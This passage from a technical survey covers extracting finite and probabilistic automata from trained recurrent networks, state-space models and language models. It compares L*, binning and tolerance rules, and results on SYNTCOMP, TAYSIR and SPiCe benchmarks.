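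That requirement is a large concession. If $u_t$ encodes only the symbol, the hidden state is a sum of separate contributions from each symbol, and a linear output with a threshold can't compute parity even on strings of length two, because no flat boundary separates 01 and 10 from 00 and 11. Fishell and colleagues combine state and symbol before the linear step, which in effect multiplies them, as a second-order network does.

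The construction also can't correct errors as the sigmoid network does, by pulling a slightly wrong hidden state back to the right one. An error of 0.001 added to the same component at every step could grow to 0.5 after 500 steps and change the output. A linear update stretches or shrinks distances in the same way everywhere, so it can't shrink them within two regions while stretching them across the boundary between the two.

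Fishell and colleagues first trained ordinary, randomly initialised state-space models on controllers from SYNTCOMP, a benchmark collection for software that designs controllers automatically. These models learned 33.3% of the benchmarks perfectly, compared with 77.3% for L* and 56.0% for RPNI, an algorithm that learns automata from recordings. The comparison is rough because the L* figure excludes runs that timed out. If the models' outputs were linear, as in the equation above, the parity argument may also explain some of their failures.

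One model got every output right on its test sequences, but its hidden states didn't cluster cleanly by controller state. The agreement between clusters and true states was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fishell and colleagues take this as evidence that training didn't recover the automaton's structure. But they looked at only the two directions in which the hidden states vary most, and states that overlap there may be separate in the full space. If the model is right on every string, the proof in the previous section guarantees an exact map from its hidden states to the minimal automaton, even if clustering doesn't find it.

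The main experiment used arbiters, controllers that decide which of several clients gets access to a shared resource, with an added rule that no client may receive more than three grants above the average. No finite automaton can follow this rule exactly, because it requires counting over the whole history. The model's starting weights came from the automaton for the original arbiter, with some random noise, and the model was then trained on the new task.

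On average, these models reached 90% accuracy 243 passes through the training data earlier than randomly initialised ones. In one task with five clients, the model that started from an automaton was almost perfect after 300 passes, while the randomly initialised one was still at 60% after 950. Some of the advantage may come from the combined encoding of state and symbol, if the randomly initialised models didn't have it. The encoding is also large, because its size is the number of states times the number of input symbols, and five request lines give 32 symbols. For the largest round-robin arbiters, some runs needed more than the graphics card's 10 GB of memory.

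Starting from an automaton makes learning faster, but it doesn't keep the network finite-state. Training can change all three matrices, and here it has to, because the new task requires counting. A user who wants a faithful automaton would still have to extract one from the trained model, and the automata L* builds would keep growing without end, as they do for $a^n b^n$.

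## What changes when outputs are probabilities or inputs are real numbers?

The algorithms described so far need a network whose outputs come from a finite set. A language-model network instead gives, after each string, a probability for every possible next symbol and for the end of the string, written \$. These probabilities change slightly whenever the hidden state does, so almost no two hidden states have exactly the same output. In an observation table, nearly every extension would have its own row, and L* would keep adding states without ever proposing a hypothesis. To use query learning, one first has to decide which outputs count as the same.

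### One network, many automata

Suppose a network over the symbols a and b has learned the following probabilities, apart from small deviations in the fourth decimal place:

| Number of bs so far | Next symbol a | Next symbol b | End (\$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 2 or more | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Three states describe this network well, but an exact learner would find a new state for almost every string, because of the small deviations. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, list several rules for treating distributions as equal, such as having the same most likely symbol or having each probability in the same bin. The table shows what a perfect learner would extract from the example network under some of these rules, and under a probability threshold, which the next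 subsection explains:

| Rule | States | What the automaton describes |
|---|---|---|
| threshold 0.1 | 1 | accepts every string |
| threshold 0.2 | 4 | accepts strings with at most two bs |
| threshold 0.3 | 1 | rejects every string |
| most likely next symbol | 1 | always predicts a |
| two equal bins, split at 0.5 | 3 | distinguishes no b, one b, and two or more |
| three equal bins, split at 1/3 and 2/3 | 2 | distinguishes no b from one or more |

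Using more bins can give fewer states. With two bins, only the 0.56 output of "two or more" falls in the upper bin. This still separates all three states, because reading a b leads to the upper bin from "one b" but not from "no b". With three bins, "one b" and "two or more" have the same binned output, before and after any continuation, so they merge into one state.

### Turning a language model into an accept-reject network

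The threshold rule is the one Weiss and colleagues used for $a^n b^n$. Given a threshold $t$, the network accepts $w_1 \dots w_n$ if

$$P(w_{i+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_i) \ge t \;\text{ for } i = 0, \dots, n-1, \qquad P(\$ \mid w_1 \dots w_n) \ge t.$$

In practice, the network gets an artificial rejecting state, which it enters after any symbol with a probability below the threshold $t$ and never leaves. This makes it an ordinary accept-reject network, so L* and the hidden-state partition work unchanged.

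The rule discards all differences in probability above the threshold $t$, which has to be low enough for every legitimate symbol to pass. If 28 symbols are equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.036, and a threshold of 0.1 rejects all of them. But if $t$ is too low, symbols that the network gives a small probability by mistake also pass.

Weiss and colleagues ran into such errors with a GRU trained on nested brackets of three types, mixed with the letters a, b and c. They set $t = 0.01$, so a symbol needed a probability of only 1% to pass. After 128 seconds, L* had produced a DFA with 26 states that recognised many correct nestings up to depth 3. The next hypothesis had 47 states, because the GRU also accepted some badly nested strings, such as `[([a]])`. Some of these errors might disappear at a higher threshold.

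They also looked for counterexamples among strings sampled from the GRU's own distribution, which are much more likely to be balanced than uniformly random ones. The first counterexample was 57 symbols long, and L* didn't finish processing it within the 400-second limit. With samples of at most ten symbols, L* proposed 23 DFAs, but the last one accepted `]]]}`, which the GRU rejects.

### Binning the probability of a whole string

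In the second track of the TAYSIR competition, density estimation, networks gave each string a number between 0 and 1. Muškardin and colleagues sorted the outputs for the known validation strings, cut the list into groups of equal size and used each group's mean as an output symbol. They replaced any other output with the nearest mean. In their example, nine outputs form three groups with means of 0.015, 0.45 and 0.83, so an output of 0.2 becomes 0.015. They could then learn an ordinary Moore machine.

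They used 10 to 20 groups for nine of the ten networks and 200 for the tenth, and stopped learning after a preset number of rounds. The machines had 55 to 1,412 states, and their mean squared errors were all below $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

These errors are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the outputs are probabilities of whole strings, they sum to at most 1, so at most $1/c$ strings can have a probability of $c$ or more. Nearly all strings therefore have outputs close to zero. A machine that outputs 0 for every string would have a mean squared error below $10^{-6}$ on any test set in which every string has a probability below 0.001.

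For the same reason, binning whole-string probabilities gives a finite automaton whatever the network has learned. All but finitely many strings are in the lowest bin, and the automaton only has to recognise the exceptions. With the three means above, the example network becomes a two-state machine, because the empty string's probability of 0.25 is nearest to 0.45 and every other string's probability is at most 0.1, which is nearest to 0.015. The machine does not represent how the number of bs affects the next symbol.

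Some systems provide only whole-string probabilities. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) presents a learner based on L# that infers next-symbol probabilities from them, and reports low errors with relatively few states on trained networks.

### Learning with a tolerance

*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapted L* to learn PDFAs, the probabilistic version of DFAs. Each state of a PDFA has one distribution, so a PDFA is like a Moore machine whose outputs are distributions.

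Their learner queries the probability of a string's last symbol given the symbols before it. The probability of the whole string would be less useful because it is close to zero for all long strings, which would make them look alike. The table starts with one column for each symbol and one for \$. A Mealy table also starts with one column per symbol, but in their table the columns together form a single output, the state's distribution.

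Two rows count as equal if they differ by at most a tolerance $t$ in every column. This relation isn't transitive. With $t = 0.1$, the example network's distributions after zero and one b count as equal because they differ by 0.07, and those after one and two b's count as equal because they differ by 0.09. But the distributions after zero and two b's differ by 0.16, so they don't count as equal. Rows that count as equal therefore don't form separate groups that could serve as states.

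The learner forms groups in four steps:

1. It clusters the rows, so that a chain of nearly equal rows can end up in one cluster.
2. It splits any cluster whose members move to different clusters on the same symbol.
3. It splits clusters further until all rows within each are equal to each other, cutting along the column in which they differ most.
4. It repeats the second step, because the third may have created new conflicts.

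Each state's distribution is then an average over its cluster, in which more probable prefixes count for more.

In the example, the first hypothesis has one state and fails on the string bb. The table then has rows for the prefixes $\varepsilon$, b and bb, and the first step puts all three in one cluster. If the third step cuts the range from 0.40 to 0.56 in half, it groups $\varepsilon$ with b. But reading b leads from $\varepsilon$ to b, which is in the same cluster, and from b to bb, which is in the other. The fourth step therefore has to separate $\varepsilon$ from b, which gives three states. Grouping b with bb instead would have caused no conflict and given two states.

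One state, rather than two, is enough to meet the tolerance, because fixed probabilities of 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25 are within 0.1 of the network's after every string. The learner does not find this one-state automaton because it compares the network's outputs with each other, whereas the tolerance is meant to limit the difference between the automaton and the network.

Weiss and colleagues prove that, whenever the learner stops, its PDFA is within $t$ of the network's next-symbol probabilities after every prefix in the table. This guarantee applies to one symbol at a time, and small differences multiply along a string. For a string of 20 $a$'s, the one-state automaton's probability is about 38 times the network's, since $(0.48/0.40)^{20} \approx 38$.

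### Bins or tolerances?

With bins, "equal" is transitive, so each string belongs to exactly one class. *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022) presents a learner based on this idea, which uses $\kappa$ bins of equal width and a discrimination tree instead of a table. It needs no clustering, and the classes are unique. In the paper's experiments, it was orders of magnitude faster than a learner with a tolerance, although the targets were randomly generated PDFAs rather than networks. Part of the speedup may come from the tree.

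The disadvantage of bins is that nearly identical probabilities can fall on different sides of a boundary. With five bins, 0.199 and 0.201 count as different, while 0.201 and 0.399 count as the same. Weiss and colleagues had considered and rejected bins for this reason.

Carrasco and colleagues show a deeper problem with tolerances: a learner may never finish, even when a one-state automaton would be close enough. In their example, the only symbol is a, and the probability of another a is 0.4 after 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on as, with the gaps growing by one each time, and 0.6 otherwise. A one-state automaton that always gives 0.5 is within 0.1 of this model. But a learner with a tolerance of 0.15 never finishes if its teacher finds a counterexample whenever one exists. The learner can't put 0.4 and 0.6 in the same state because they differ by more than 0.15, so each of its states gives one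 or the other. With finitely many states and one symbol, the automaton's outputs must eventually repeat in a fixed pattern, but the gaps in the model keep growing, so there is always another counterexample.

With three equal bins, 0.4 and 0.6 are both in the middle bin, so the learner needs only one state. But if the two probabilities were 0.33 and 0.34, the tolerance would give one state and the three bins would give infinitely many. Whether a finite automaton exists can therefore depend on the rule as well as the network.

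### Results on language-model networks

Weiss and colleagues tested their learner on two-layer LSTMs trained on ten tasks from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol. They compared it with spectral extraction and $n$-gram models. Spectral extraction fills a large table with the network's probabilities and uses linear algebra to find a small weighted automaton that roughly reproduces the table. The automaton isn't deterministic, and its outputs need not be valid probabilities. An $n$-gram model predicts the next symbol from the last $n - 1$ symbols, using counts from five million samples.

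The percentages below are the share of steps at which a model's most likely next symbol differed from the network's:

| SPiCe task | Symbols | PDFA | States in the PDFA | Spectral | $n$-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8.4% | 4,988 | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 20 | 9.3% | 152 | 31.9% | 33.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 8.0% | 962 | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 10 | 32.7% | 675 | 46.6% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 33 | 30.1% | 4,999 | 45.3% | 9.9% |
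| 6 | 60 | 59.3% | 5,000 | 70.5% | 28.5% |
| 7 | 20 | 62.6% | 4,996 | 80.1% | 44.1% |
| 9 | 11 | 50.3% | 4,992 | 30.3% | 12.3% |
| 10 | 20 | 65.1% | 4,987 | 84.5% | 34.8% |
| 14 | 27 | 44.2% | 4,999 | 53.1% | 7.9% |

The PDFAs were closer to the network than the spectral automata were on eight of the ten tasks. But the $n$-gram models were far better than both on the six tasks from task 4 onwards. Seven of the PDFAs have almost exactly 5,000 states because the learner stopped at its limit of 5,000 prefixes, so their sizes don't show how many states the networks would need.

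Task 1 shows how much the tolerance matters. With $t = 0.1$, the learner accepted a one-state automaton that disagreed with the network at 37.6% of steps. With $t = 0.05$, it produced the 152 states in the table. For that run, Weiss and colleagues also changed the setting that makes the learner ignore very unlikely symbols. The learner ignores them by default because a network rarely gives a probability of exactly 0 to symbols it has never seen, and following them can lead to many useless states. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the learner accepts a hypothesis too quickly.

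The learner did much better on networks trained on small PDFAs. Three of these PDFAs, with nine, five and four states, depend on information from arbitrarily far back in the string. The learner recovered the structure of all three in 15 to 73 seconds and always predicted the same symbol as the network. The spectral automata were nearly as accurate but had 44 to 80 states, and the $n$-gram models were wrong at 12% to 19% of steps.

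It also recovered all seven Tomita grammars, modified so that accepting states give the symbol 0 a probability of 0.665 and rejecting states give it 0.285. These values are almost four tolerances apart, so the outputs of a moderately accurate network can be grouped without ambiguity. The probabilities in the harder SPiCe tasks probably have no such gaps.

The largest of these alphabets has 60 symbols, whereas a large language model may have a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. With 50,000 tokens, the learner would have to check 50,000 transitions for every state. Restricting what the model can generate can reduce this number. Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, combine a language model with an automaton that allows only certain strings, or with a sampling rule that keeps only the $k$ most likely symbols. All other symbols then have probability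 0, and the learned PDFA leaves out their transitions. The PDFA therefore describes the model only under those restrictions.

### Weighted automata from hidden states

At each step, a weighted automaton is described by a vector of real numbers, one for each state, much as a network is described by its hidden state. Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, learn such automata from networks that output one real number per string. In their version of L*, the table is closed when every extension's row is approximately a weighted sum of rows already in the table. To find counterexamples, they use regression to map hidden states to the automaton's vectors, a continuous counterpart of the state correspondence described earlier. The teacher then prioritizes strings whose hidden states map to unexplored areas.

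They tested this on LSTMs trained to imitate random weighted automata. When the training strings were uniformly random, the mean squared error was about $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$, a typical error of 0.02 on outputs between 0 and 1. Trying strings in order of length gave $4.2 \times 10^{-4}$ in about the same time, so using the hidden states didn't help. It did help when the training strings followed a restricted pattern, probably because the search then wasted less time on strings the network had never been trained on.

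The extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. Those extracted from an LSTM trained on a weighted version of balanced parentheses were broadly correct only up to nesting depth 1 or 2, depending on how thoroughly the teacher searched.

### Real-valued inputs

Real-valued inputs, such as sensor readings, cause a different problem because an observation table needs a row for every symbol that can follow each state, and there are infinitely many real numbers. One could divide the inputs into finitely many classes and query one representative of each, but the network might respond differently to other inputs in the same class.

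Slimi and colleagues, whose method works from recorded runs, also divide the inputs into classes in advance. Their lattice automata have transitions labelled with intervals, or with boxes if each input is a vector. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It arranges the runs in a tree, in which runs share a path as long as their inputs belong to the same classes.
2. It labels each transition with the smallest interval that contains all the inputs recorded there. If the first inputs of four runs are 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3, the label is [1.4, 3.39].
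3. It stores with each state the smallest box that contains the hidden states recorded there.
4. It merges states that have the same output if the centres of their boxes point in similar directions from the origin.

If two runs pass through the same input classes but have different outputs, the classes are too coarse and the user has to choose finer ones. The final automaton accepts every recorded string that the network accepted. It may also accept strings that the network rejects, because merging creates new paths. It may reject strings whose inputs lie outside the recorded intervals. In the example above, the automaton has no transition for a first input of 5 unless merging or further runs widen the interval.

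The merging rule ignores how far a hidden state is from the origin. A network that counts by increasing a single positive unit has hidden states that all point in the same direction, so the rule would merge any that have the same output, even if the same later inputs would produce different outputs from them.

Slimi and colleagues also tested the method on a new real-valued version of the Tomita grammars, in which numbers from 0 to 10 represent one symbol and negative numbers down to −10 represent the other. For grammar 4, the network has to reject any sequence with three negative numbers in a row. The automata were the same sizes as those for the original grammars and again agreed with the networks on all test sequences.

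This shows that the method can handle an infinite set of inputs, but the test is easy. The inputs divide naturally by sign, which is also how the languages are defined, and this division makes the task almost the same as learning the original grammars over two symbols. For a network trained on real sensor data, nobody would know the right classes in advance, and Slimi and colleagues leave such applications to future work.
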